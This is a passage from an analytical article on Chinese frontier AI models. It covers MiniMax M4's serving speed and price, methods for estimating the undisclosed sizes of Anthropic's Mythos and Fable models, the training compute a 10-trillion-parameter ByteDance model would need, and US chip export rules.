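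MiniMax says this hides the loading time completely. That can be true only while the drives keep up, because a layer's attention doesn't start until all its blocks have arrived, and a late block would delay the token.

Other Chinese developers are working on the same problem. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes compressing the key-value cache so that it uses less HBM and SSD capacity.

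### Speed on Chinese chips

MiniMax runs M4 on two Chinese systems, Huawei's Ascend 950DT chip and the Zhenwu M890 SuperNode, a large group of linked chips from Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head. MiniMax's main speed figures are for the Huawei chip.

A chip that serves more users at once produces more tokens in total but delivers them to each user more slowly, so a throughput figure needs to be given with the speed per user. Eastmoney's *MiniMax发布3T级开源旗舰M4 已在国产芯片超节点上推理部署* (2026) reported that M4 produces 1,589 tokens a second per 950DT chip when each user receives 100 tokens a second, which averages about 16 users per chip.

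MiniMax says this is three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 at the same speed per user, although the 950DT has half the GB300's HBM capacity and 13 per cent of its computing power. That would put Kimi at about 530 tokens a second per chip. The comparison does not show that Huawei's chip is faster than Nvidia's, because the models are different and M4 does less arithmetic per token. MiniMax also used its own measurements for M4 but took Kimi's from the research firm SemiAnalysis. The comparison was made at 100 tokens a second per user, and 박 points out that above about 130, M4 on the 950DT falls behind two other Chinese models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on the GB300.

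MiniMax also writes in the launch post that MSA2 raised throughput 4.48-fold for reading a prompt and 8-fold for writing an answer. These figures cover only the attention calculation and leave out the indexer, so M4 as a whole gained less. Outsiders cannot repeat any of the efficiency tests until MiniMax publishes the weights.

Fast, cheap output also helps MiniMax with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. For M4, this stage used 20 per cent as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning and testing together account for 30 to 40 per cent of MiniMax's research and development compute. The company says it used several kinds of chip during development, including in pre-training.

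### Price and MiniMax's own test results

Outside China, M4 costs $0.80 per million input tokens, $0.05 per million stored input tokens and $3.10 per million output tokens. In China, the corresponding prices are 5, 0.3 and 20 yuan. M4's output price is less than a third of the $10 that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3.1 Pro and about half of Qwen3.8-Max's launch price of $6. M4 has fewer active parameters than K3.1 Pro, but that alone would not explain the price gap. Its smaller cache probably also contributes, and MiniMax may be accepting a lower margin to win back customers. M4's rates are the same however long the input is, whereas M3 cost more for inputs above 512,000 tokens.

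MiniMax reported that M4 scored higher than every other Chinese open model on 27 of 30 tests, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on the other three. Caixin noted that M4 still trailed the best closed models from abroad. On FrontierCode-AA 2.0, a coding test, M4 scored 33.0 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 48.8. On SWE-Marathon, M4 scored 44.0, only slightly above the 42.0 that Moonshot had reported for the original K3, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3.

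Some of the 30 comparisons are uneven. On Code Arena, an automatic grader scored M4 while human voters scored its competitors. MiniMax's own M3.1 Flash graded two of the finance tests. Outside testers ran some of the other tests through MiniMax's API, which makes those results more trustworthy. M3's launch scores had also looked strong, but the model was poorly received.

### The delayed weights

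MiniMax set no date for releasing M4's weights, whereas it promised M3's within 10 days of launch and has since published them. It will release M4's weights after safety tests by its own staff and outside evaluators, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a listing based on the launch post. MiniMax had not published a licence either, so it was unclear what users would be allowed to do with the model. Outsiders cannot verify the company's figure of 2.74 trillion parameters until the weights are available.

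The tests matter more for a model that people can download than for one that runs only on its developer's servers. MiniMax has reduced some of M4's cybersecurity abilities in the public version and will offer a separate Cyber edition only to approved security research institutions. It can tighten those limits on its own servers at any time, but it cannot recall downloaded weights, and a skilled user could train the model further to restore the weakened abilities.

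Concerns that the model could break encryption may be part of the reason for the delay. MiniMax's head of AI safety told the South China Morning Post that an M4 model had broken several algorithms submitted to NIST, the US standards agency, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *MiniMax restricts some M4 capabilities and delays weights release over encryption-breaking concerns* (2026). CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) instead attributes the results to a separate internal model called MIM. If CoinLab is right, M4's weights might not give users this ability. NIST receives many more algorithms than it adopts, so breaking several submissions does not necessarily endanger encryption that people use.

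## Anthropic's Mythos and the undisclosed sizes of American models

In the best-known comparison in the ByteDance story, the Financial Times wrote that ByteDance's model could be close in size to Mythos, the most advanced system of the American company Anthropic. Outsiders cannot yet check this because Anthropic has never published a parameter count for Mythos, whereas MiniMax eventually published a size that they could compare with the leak about its model.

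### Mythos and Fable

Anthropic released the first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Only a small group of cybersecurity teams and companies that maintain critical software could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic initially considered the model too dangerous for general release. Its main concern was that models of this class are very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software.

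On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier finds one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

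Mythos became the standard for ByteDance to match mainly because of its ability. At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led on nearly every test it had run, and The Next Web wrote, citing the Financial Times, that ByteDance meant its model to rival Mythos. Mythos's size was already a subject of rumour in March, when the website Geeky Gadgets reported that Anthropic had unveiled a "Claude Mythos 5" with 10 trillion parameters. AInauten's *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World's Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter* (2026) found no announcement, press release or technical paper from Anthropic to support the claim.

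### The estimates of 8 and 5 trillion parameters

The Financial Times gave smaller numbers, citing "industry estimates" of about 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5. Neither the Reuters story in Asharq Al-Awsat nor the Chinese summary by 凤凰网科技 identifies who made the estimates or gives their method or margin of error. Nobody appears to have published a calculation that produces either number.

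The two estimates, 8 trillion parameters for Mythos 5 and 5 trillion for Fable 5, also contradict Anthropic's June announcement, which calls Mythos 5 "the same underlying model as Fable 5", with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the same, and so did DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, which lists the parameter count as undisclosed. A single model cannot have two parameter counts, so at least one estimate is wrong, and both may be.

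The safeguards do not explain why Fable 5's estimated size is 3 trillion parameters smaller than Mythos 5's. Counting Fable 5's classifiers as part of the model would make its estimate larger than Mythos 5's.

A mix-up of names is more plausible. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview cost more than twice as much, although Anthropic describes the newer model as comparable or somewhat stronger in most cases. Building a smaller model is one way to cut the price that much, so someone may have estimated 8 trillion parameters for Mythos Preview and 5 trillion for Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June under two names. This is a guess, but if it is right, Mythos 5 has about 5 trillion parameters, and ByteDance's model could be up to twice as large.

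The contradiction also affects the Financial Times's comparison of ByteDance with other Chinese laboratories. The newspaper reported that the others were training models on the scale of Fable 5 rather than Mythos. Since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same size, the comparison does not show that ByteDance's model is larger than theirs.

Anthropic's November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Anthropic has not disclosed whether that model is the same size as the June one.

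### Estimating size from speed and price

Outsiders can estimate a model's undisclosed size in several ways. One uses the speed at which a service generates text. A chip must read a model's parameters from memory before it can use them, so this speed limits how large the model can be.

1. The estimator measures the speed. If a user receives 50 tokens a second, each token takes 20 milliseconds.
2. The next step is to find how much data the hardware can read in that time. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* lists a memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes a second for Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. In 20 milliseconds, it can read about 11.5 terabytes.
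3. The estimator converts bytes into parameters. At 8 bits each, 11.5 terabytes hold 11.5 trillion parameters. At 4 bits, they hold 23 trillion.
4. The chips also spend time reading the key-value cache and exchanging data. If that takes half of the 20 milliseconds, the limits fall to about 5.8 trillion and 11.5 trillion.

In this example, the limit ranges from below 6 trillion to 23 trillion because the precision and overhead are uncertain. Speculative decoding, a common shortcut, can raise it further. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass. If the large model accepts three tokens per pass, it reads its parameters a third as often, and the limit triples.

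For a mixture of experts, the limit applies to the parameters that the rack reads in each pass, which may not be the whole model. When the rack serves many users at once, their tokens together use nearly all the experts, so the parameters read are close to the total. With few users, many experts stay unread and the total could be much larger. In that case, the estimator has to guess how sparse the model is. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel, a chip analyst, describes Anthropic's models as denser than OpenAI's. If so, an estimator who applied OpenAI's sparsity to Anthropic's active parameters would overestimate the total size of Anthropic's models.

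Price is an even weaker guide to model size, because it includes a profit margin unknown to outsiders. The Chinese models of known size show how weak it is. Suppose that total parameters rise in proportion to the price of output tokens, and that Fable 5's $50 price follows the same rule.

| Model used for comparison | Total parameters | Price per million output tokens | Implied size of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
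| Kimi K3, at launch | 2.8 trillion | $15 | 9 trillion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | $10 | 14 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max, at launch | 2.4 trillion | $6 | 20 trillion |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | $3.10 | 44 trillion |

The four models are almost the same size, but the estimates based on them differ nearly fivefold. Even the two Kimi models, which are the same size, lead to estimates of 9 and 14 trillion parameters. All four estimates are probably too high, because Anthropic can charge more than its Chinese competitors for a stronger model.

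Alan D. Thompson, who publishes size estimates on LifeArchitect, combined price with ability, the chips available for training, and comparisons with open models. In February 2025 Thompson put Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 3 trillion parameters, and Musk gave the same number that November. Thompson counts Grok-4 as a second success, but by Musk's account both models are based on the same 3-trillion-parameter size, so the two matches are hardly independent. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026), estimates from speed and price are typically uncertain by a factor of two or more. A factor of two would turn an estimate of 3 trillion into a range of 1.5 to 6 trillion.

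### Estimating size from rare facts

Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, proposed a method for estimating a model's size that does not depend on hardware or prices. A model can calculate a sum, but it cannot work out the year a minor museum opened, so it has to store that fact in its parameters. Each parameter can hold only a little information, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

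1. Li collected 1,400 questions, many of them about founding years or the research of little-known computer scientists, and sorted them into seven levels of obscurity. Six models of increasing size set the boundaries between the levels.
2. To calibrate the test, Li used the scores of 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points.
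3. Li fitted a straight line to the scores, with size on a logarithmic scale. The published results correspond to A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242, where A is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven levels, and N is the number of parameters in billions.
4. For a closed model, Li measured A and solved the equation for N.

Fable 5 scored 80.5 per cent. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.805 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.54, and 10 to the power of 3.54 is about 3,500. The unit is billions of parameters, so the estimate is about 3.5 trillion, with a 90 per cent prediction range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The estimate also applies to Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model.

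The range is so wide because a change of one percentage point in the score changes the size estimate by about 16 per cent. A model with 8 trillion parameters would score only about 3 points more than one with 5 trillion. Li's method therefore cannot distinguish between the two industry estimates, and it does not rule out the 10 trillion parameters rumoured in March.

For an MoE model, the score follows total parameters more closely than active ones, so in principle the method suits this question. In one small test, Li treated MiniMax M3 as a closed model and estimated its size at 313 billion parameters, with a range of 98 billion to 1 trillion. MiniMax's published figure of about 428 billion falls within that range, though the estimate was a little over a quarter too low.

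When Li left each open model out of the calibration and then estimated its size, 72 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of two. But the estimate for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, was about 490 billion, and the estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, was about 18 billion. The error could be larger for Fable 5, because only two or three models in the calibration had 1 trillion parameters or more, and Li had to extend the line without data beyond the largest, which had 1.6 trillion. Adding Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max to the calibration would help.

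The method fails most often with Anthropic's models because they refuse to answer when unsure. Li scores a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so frequent refusals lower a model's estimated size. Without step-by-step reasoning, the estimates were about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6, 538 billion for Opus 4.7 and 236 billion for Opus 4.8. Li attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats the figures for such models as lower bounds. If Fable 5 also refused questions it could have answered, it is larger than estimated.

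### How much the scoring rules matter

Li's first version, from April 2026, gave much larger estimates, including 9.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious problems.

The first problem was in the scoring. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, which should have given small models negative scores on the hardest levels, where they mostly guess. According to the paper, negative scores stayed negative, but the program raised them to zero. This narrowed the gap between small and large models, so a given lead in score corresponded to a much larger difference in size, which inflated the estimates for the best closed models. The second problem was that at least 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, often because two researchers shared a name.

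Correcting both problems cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC took this as evidence that the estimates depend too heavily on choices of method, though they considered the underlying idea sound. They did not claim that 1.5 trillion was the true size.

Li agreed in a reply and said that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days. Li also listed the results of other reasonable scoring rules and calibration sets, which gave estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

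The 3.5 trillion estimate for Fable 5 comes from a revised version, in which Li stopped subtracting points for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions. That version estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion. The reply also didn't subtract points for wrong answers but estimated 7.6 trillion, so even the corrected estimates are not very stable. The prediction range for Fable 5 covers the scatter of the open models around the line, but not the effect of different rules.

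### Estimating size from memorised texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) estimates model size using famous texts instead of obscure facts. Almost every large model was trained on *Hamlet*, the Bible and *Alice in Wonderland*, but larger models memorize more of the exact wording. Nikolić gave models fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and counted how often they produced the correct next word. He then converted the results into parameter counts using a curve fitted to 19 dense models of known size. When he left each of these models out of the fit in turn and estimated its size from the others, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size.

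The calibration on dense models does not carry over to MoE models, so Nikolić reports only lower bounds for them. Each bound is either half the size read from the curve or the size of the largest dense model that the tested model clearly beats, whichever is higher. The bounds held for all 16 open MoE models in the study but were often far below the models' actual sizes. For example, the bound for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has 1 trillion parameters, was 111 billion.

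Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest lower bound of the closed models, at 433 billion parameters. For the open MoE models, the lower bound was between 11 and 86 per cent of the true size. If the same is true of Opus 4.6, it has between 0.5 and 3.9 trillion parameters, which is compatible with Li's estimate but hardly narrows it. Nikolić's study came out in May, before Fable 5, and did not include a Mythos model. The study could not easily include models whose step-by-step reasoning users cannot switch off, because reasoning could help a model find the next word and make it look larger.

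### The sizes Musk has given for Grok

Sometimes someone who knows a model's size discloses it, so outsiders don't need to estimate. Musk has done this repeatedly for Grok, the model series from xAI, which became SpaceXAI in 2026. He told an investment conference in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. In August 2026, 陈 and 高 wrote that xAI had enlarged Grok's base model from 0.5 to 1.5 trillion parameters and planned 6 trillion for the next generation. Basenor's *xAI's 2T Model* (2026) identifies the 1.5-trillion-parameter model as the base of Grok 4.5 and quotes a July post by Musk about a 2-trillion-parameter successor that had nearly finished its initial training.

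| Model | Stated size | Li's estimate and 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 3 trillion | 2.1 trillion (0.6 to 6.6) |
| Grok 4 | 3 trillion | 2.0 trillion (0.6 to 6.3) |
| Base model before the 1.5-trillion one | 0.5 trillion | 0.7 trillion (0.2 to 2.2), if this was Grok 4.20 |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion | – |
| Successor in training in July 2026 | 2 trillion | – |
| Grok 5 | 6 trillion (planned) | – |

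The stated sizes fall within Li's ranges, and Li's figures also show a large drop from Grok 4 to Grok 4.20. This somewhat supports both Musk's numbers and Li's method, though a number can easily fall within a tenfold range.

A statement like Musk's comes with no error range. It is useful only if the speaker knows the number and is describing the model that customers will get, and a planned model often differs from the one released. Musk expected Grok 5 in early 2026, but xAI released Grok 4.5 in July with a quarter of the planned parameters, and the next model in training had a third. ByteDance's 10 trillion figure also describes an unfinished model, and it comes from unnamed insiders rather than the owner.

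A newer model is also not always larger. Grok 4.5 has half as many parameters as Grok 4, which came out a year earlier. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Musk called Grok 4.5 "an Opus-class model", but that describes its ability and doesn't reveal the size of Anthropic's Opus models. Similarly, Mythos 5 could be smaller than Mythos Preview and still perform better.

### How close ByteDance's model is to Mythos

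The reported size of ByteDance's model can be compared only loosely with the estimates for Anthropic's. Between them, LatePost and the Financial Times put ByteDance's model at 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Li's range for the model behind Mythos 5 and Fable 5 is 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. ByteDance's model could therefore be anywhere from less than half to about nine times the size of Mythos 5. With Li's central estimate of 3.5 trillion, it would be 1.4 to 2.9 times as large.

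The claim that ByteDance's model is "close to the size of Mythos" is therefore possible but unproven. It depends on an unsourced estimate of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos, which the Financial Times printed beside a different figure for the same underlying model. The evidence suggests that both models have trillions of parameters, but it doesn't show which is larger, and there is almost no evidence about their active parameters.

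Mythos has changed since the Financial Times made the comparison. The August estimates were for Mythos 5, but if ByteDance releases its model in 2027, customers will compare it with Mythos 5.2 or a successor.

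## The computing power, data and chips a 10-trillion-parameter model needs

The cost of training ByteDance's planned model depends on its active parameters, its training data and the chips used to train it. ByteDance has disclosed none of these, so any estimate must rely on figures from comparable models.

### Training compute and time

The following example rests on five assumptions.

1. The model has 10 trillion total parameters, the top of the reported range.
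2. It is as sparse as Kimi K3, with 3.7 per cent of its parameters active, or about 370 billion. At the sparsity of MiniMax M4, 2.4 per cent, about 240 billion would be active.
3. It trains on 50 trillion tokens. Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen3-Max.
4. It trains on 30,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips. According to Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a B300 performs at about 2.5 times the level of an H100, Nvidia's standard chip of 2022. That makes roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision.
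5. The chips average 40 per cent of that speed, because they spend the rest of the time waiting for data or for one another. Engineers call this percentage utilisation.

By the usual approximation, training takes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so a model with 370 billion active parameters trained on 50 trillion tokens needs about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 40 per cent utilisation, each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 30,000 chips perform 2.6 × 10²⁴ a day and would finish the run in about 43 days. With 240 billion active parameters, the run would need 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and take 28 days. A dense model of 10 trillion parameters would need 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and more than three years on the same chips, so ByteDance is unlikely to build one.

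Utilisation is the least certain of the hardware figures, but it can be checked against a published example. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the South Korean company's plan to train a mixture-of-experts model with 33 billion active parameters for about 70 days on 512 B200 chips, which are about as fast as B300s. The company pre-trained the model on 8.2 trillion tokens. If the run kept to the plan, each chip averaged about 5.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or 21 per cent utilisation. ByteDance's engineers may achieve higher utilisation, but a cluster of 30,000 chips loses more time to communication than one of 512.

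The table shows how the result changes with the amount of data, the sparsity and the utilisation.

| Training tokens | Compute with 370 billion active | Days at 40% / 21% | Compute with 240 billion active | Days at 40% / 21% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15.5 trillion (as for Kimi K2) | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 13 / 25 | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 9 / 16 |
| 50 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 43 / 82 | 7.2 × 10²⁵ | 28 / 53 |
| 100 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 86 / 163 | 1.4 × 10²⁶ | 56 / 106 |
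| 150 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 128 / 245 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 83 / 159 |
| 200 trillion | 4.4 × 10²⁶ | 171 / 327 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ | 111 / 212 |

Fifty trillion tokens is a modest amount for a model this large. It comes to 5 tokens per parameter, while Moonshot trained K2 on about 15 per parameter. At K2's ratio, ByteDance would need about 150 trillion tokens.

Pre-training can take three to six months, a range The Next Web also repeated, and that is consistent with these figures. With 370 billion active parameters, 30,000 chips could process between about 55 trillion and 210 trillion tokens in that time, depending on utilisation. But the number of chips is an assumption, and 15,000 chips would process only half as many tokens. At 5 trillion parameters, the lower end of the reported range, all the compute figures and numbers of days in the table would halve.

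The estimate excludes failed runs, small trial models and reinforcement learning. For M4, reinforcement learning added 20 per cent to pre-training compute. The same share would raise the estimate for the first case to 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### Memory

At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters occupy 5 terabytes. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 18 chips could hold the weights. Huawei's Ascend 950DT has 144 gigabytes, according to the research group Epoch AI, so ByteDance would need 35 of them, or 53 of Huawei's 96-gigabyte version. These are minimums, because a working service also needs memory for its users' key-value caches. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, whose weights take up less than a third as much space.

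Training takes more memory. At the 6 bytes per parameter that Moonshot used for K2, the parameters and their corrections would need 60 terabytes, the memory of about 210 B300s, which is less than 1 per cent of the 30,000 chips in the example. Memory was the main obstacle for Alibaba's M6-10T in 2021, but a company with enough chips to train a 10-trillion-parameter model properly in 2026 will have ample memory for it.

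### Comparison with other training runs

Few developers publish enough information to calculate training compute, so most estimates for the largest Chinese models assume the developer used as much data as it did for an earlier model.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed, from K2) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
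| MiniMax M4 | 66 billion | 29.2 trillion (assumed, from M2) | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95 billion | 36 trillion (assumed, from Qwen3-Max) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Example, at M4's sparsity | 240 billion | 50 trillion (assumed) | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Example, at K3's sparsity | 370 billion | 50 trillion (assumed) | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

At K3's sparsity, the example needs about 11 times as much compute as K3 and 5 times as much as Qwen3.8-Max. It has 3.6 times as many parameters as K3, and the rest of the increase comes from more data.

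The run would not be exceptional by American standards. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, about a third of the example. Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, more than four times the example. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published training compute for their 2026 models.

### ByteDance's budget

Thirty thousand B300s would cost $1.2 billion at Epoch AI's approximate price of $40,000 each, not counting buildings, networking and power. ByteDance can afford that. In December 2025, SiliconANGLE's *TiKTok parent ByteDance to beef up AI infrastructure spending to $23B* (2025) summarised a Financial Times report that the company planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) for 2026. About 85 billion yuan ($12 billion) of this was for AI processors, ten times the cost of the 30,000 B300s.

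In May, two people familiar with ByteDance's plans told the South China Morning Post that its planned capital spending for 2026 had risen to more than 200 billion yuan, or $30 billion (Feng, 2026, *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom*). Part of the increase covered higher memory chip prices rather than extra computing power. By September, ByteDance was considering spending up to $70 billion for the year and might spend $100 billion on AI in 2027 if business conditions stayed good (丁, 2026, *银行“抢着借钱”，字节贷款近2000亿搞AI*). These figures come from unnamed sources, and the last two describe discussions rather than decisions.

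Lenders evidently believe ByteDance can pay. *ByteDance raises $29.6bn, Asia’s second-biggest loan this year* (Dina, 2026) reported that ByteDance had sought $20 billion and that banks offered more than $30 billion, at a lower interest margin than on its previous foreign loan. The company's net profit fell slightly from a year earlier, to $20 billion in the first half of 2026, because of its AI investments, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*.

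The budget also has to cover chips for serving customers, who used 180 trillion tokens a day in June. Training the new model requires the same hardware that Doubao and Seedance use. If ByteDance spent only a tenth of its original processor budget on the new model, it could still pay for 30,000 B300s, but US law restricts Nvidia from selling them to ByteDance.

### Nvidia chips inside China

US export rules measure a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP, which is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A B300 performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 40,000. Nvidia's older H200 has a TPP of about 16,000.

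In January 2026 the US Commerce Department relaxed its policy on exporting chips to China if their total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000, a limit that admits the H200 and excludes the B300. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires officials to review each case instead of presuming they will refuse it. A laboratory in the United States must test every shipment, and total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has sold for use in the United States.

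The Chinese government was a second obstacle. According to Feng, by 9 May it had not yet allowed Chinese companies to import the H200, partly because it wants them to buy Chinese chips. ByteDance would need about 75,000 H200s to match the 30,000 B300s in the example.

### Nvidia chips outside China

Chinese companies have also used Nvidia chips abroad. The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story, reported that they were training models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Chinese law bars companies from taking private data out of the country, so they have to stay in China to train a model on a Chinese customer's own records. This restriction does not affect pre-training on public text.

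ByteDance could not buy the best chips through a foreign subsidiary unless the exporter had a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement, which dates from 2023, covers any company whose ultimate parent is Chinese, wherever the subsidiary is. The requirement left Chinese companies free to rent chips owned by others, and the guidance did not require legitimate data centres to stop using chips they already had.

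A new rule closed much of that gap in November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to the law firm.

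"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to the Korean news site iNews24. About 300 B300s reach that limit, so the cluster in the example would exceed it a hundredfold. A company cannot avoid the limit by splitting its work among several sites, because linked data centres that share a workload count as one, according to a commentary on the Chinese site Huxiu. The rule has an exception for commercial recommendation systems, which ByteDance could perhaps use for TikTok's video feed but not to train a language model.

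Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher than normal risk of diversion to other countries. There is an exception for customers based in the United States. Officials singled out Singapore and Malaysia after the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers and is under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story.

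The rule may have come too late to affect ByteDance's current run. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies with sales in progress have 90 days to obtain licences. That period ends in the middle of February 2027. If pre-training began in August and takes six months, it will be over by then. The licence requirement also applies to deliveries of chips, so it restricts new data centres more than those already running. ByteDance has not disclosed where it is training the model. The rule would affect a later, larger model much more, unless ByteDance can train it on Chinese hardware.

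### Chinese chips

Seed disclosed in Zhu Wenjia's December speech that it had pre-trained its open Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and would use what it had learned for larger runs on the next generation of Chinese hardware. The best-known Seed-OSS model, released in 2025, has 36 billion parameters, all of them active, and ByteDance says it was trained on 12 trillion tokens. A run of that size takes about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, one forty-third of the compute in the example. Pre-training Seed-OSS showed that ByteDance's software works on Chinese chips, but a 10-trillion-parameter run would use many more chips at once, and most of the difficulties come from connecting them.

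Other Chinese companies report larger efforts. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, has finished a one-gigawatt data centre that contains only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it, according to a report summarised in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026). Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

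Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, makes much slower chips than Nvidia. By Epoch AI's figures, its best chip for training large models, the Ascend 950DT, is about half as fast as an Nvidia H100. ByteDance would need about 150,000 of them to equal 30,000 B300s on paper, and probably more in practice because Huawei's software is less mature. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 in 2026, so one training run would need nearly half the year's supply. At an assumed $20,000 each, the 150,000 chips would cost $3 billion, two and a half times as much as the B300s.

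The supply of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia will make the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Much of Huawei's production still uses foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. If it used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until the end of 2028.

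Cottier and Bye, also of Epoch AI, examined what this means for one site, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia.

1. They counted the cooling units on the roofs in satellite images and estimated how much heat these could remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for dense AI hardware, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts for computing.
2. They looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred fan blades. Three of the four buildings appeared to be running.
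3. They used Huawei's estimated chip sales, with a delay of four months between sale and installation, to work out which chips were inside. The result was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They converted these into the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The training run in the example uses the equivalent of 75,000 H100s for about 40 days, which would take up nearly all of Horinger. Colossus 2 could do the same work in under three days at the same utilisation. Spare capacity also lets a laboratory test more designs before the final run and start again if a run fails.

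China is less short of data-centre buildings and electricity than of chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts China's data-centre capacity at more than 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States. That is over 40 per cent of the American capacity, while Huawei's chip output is a far smaller share of Nvidia's.

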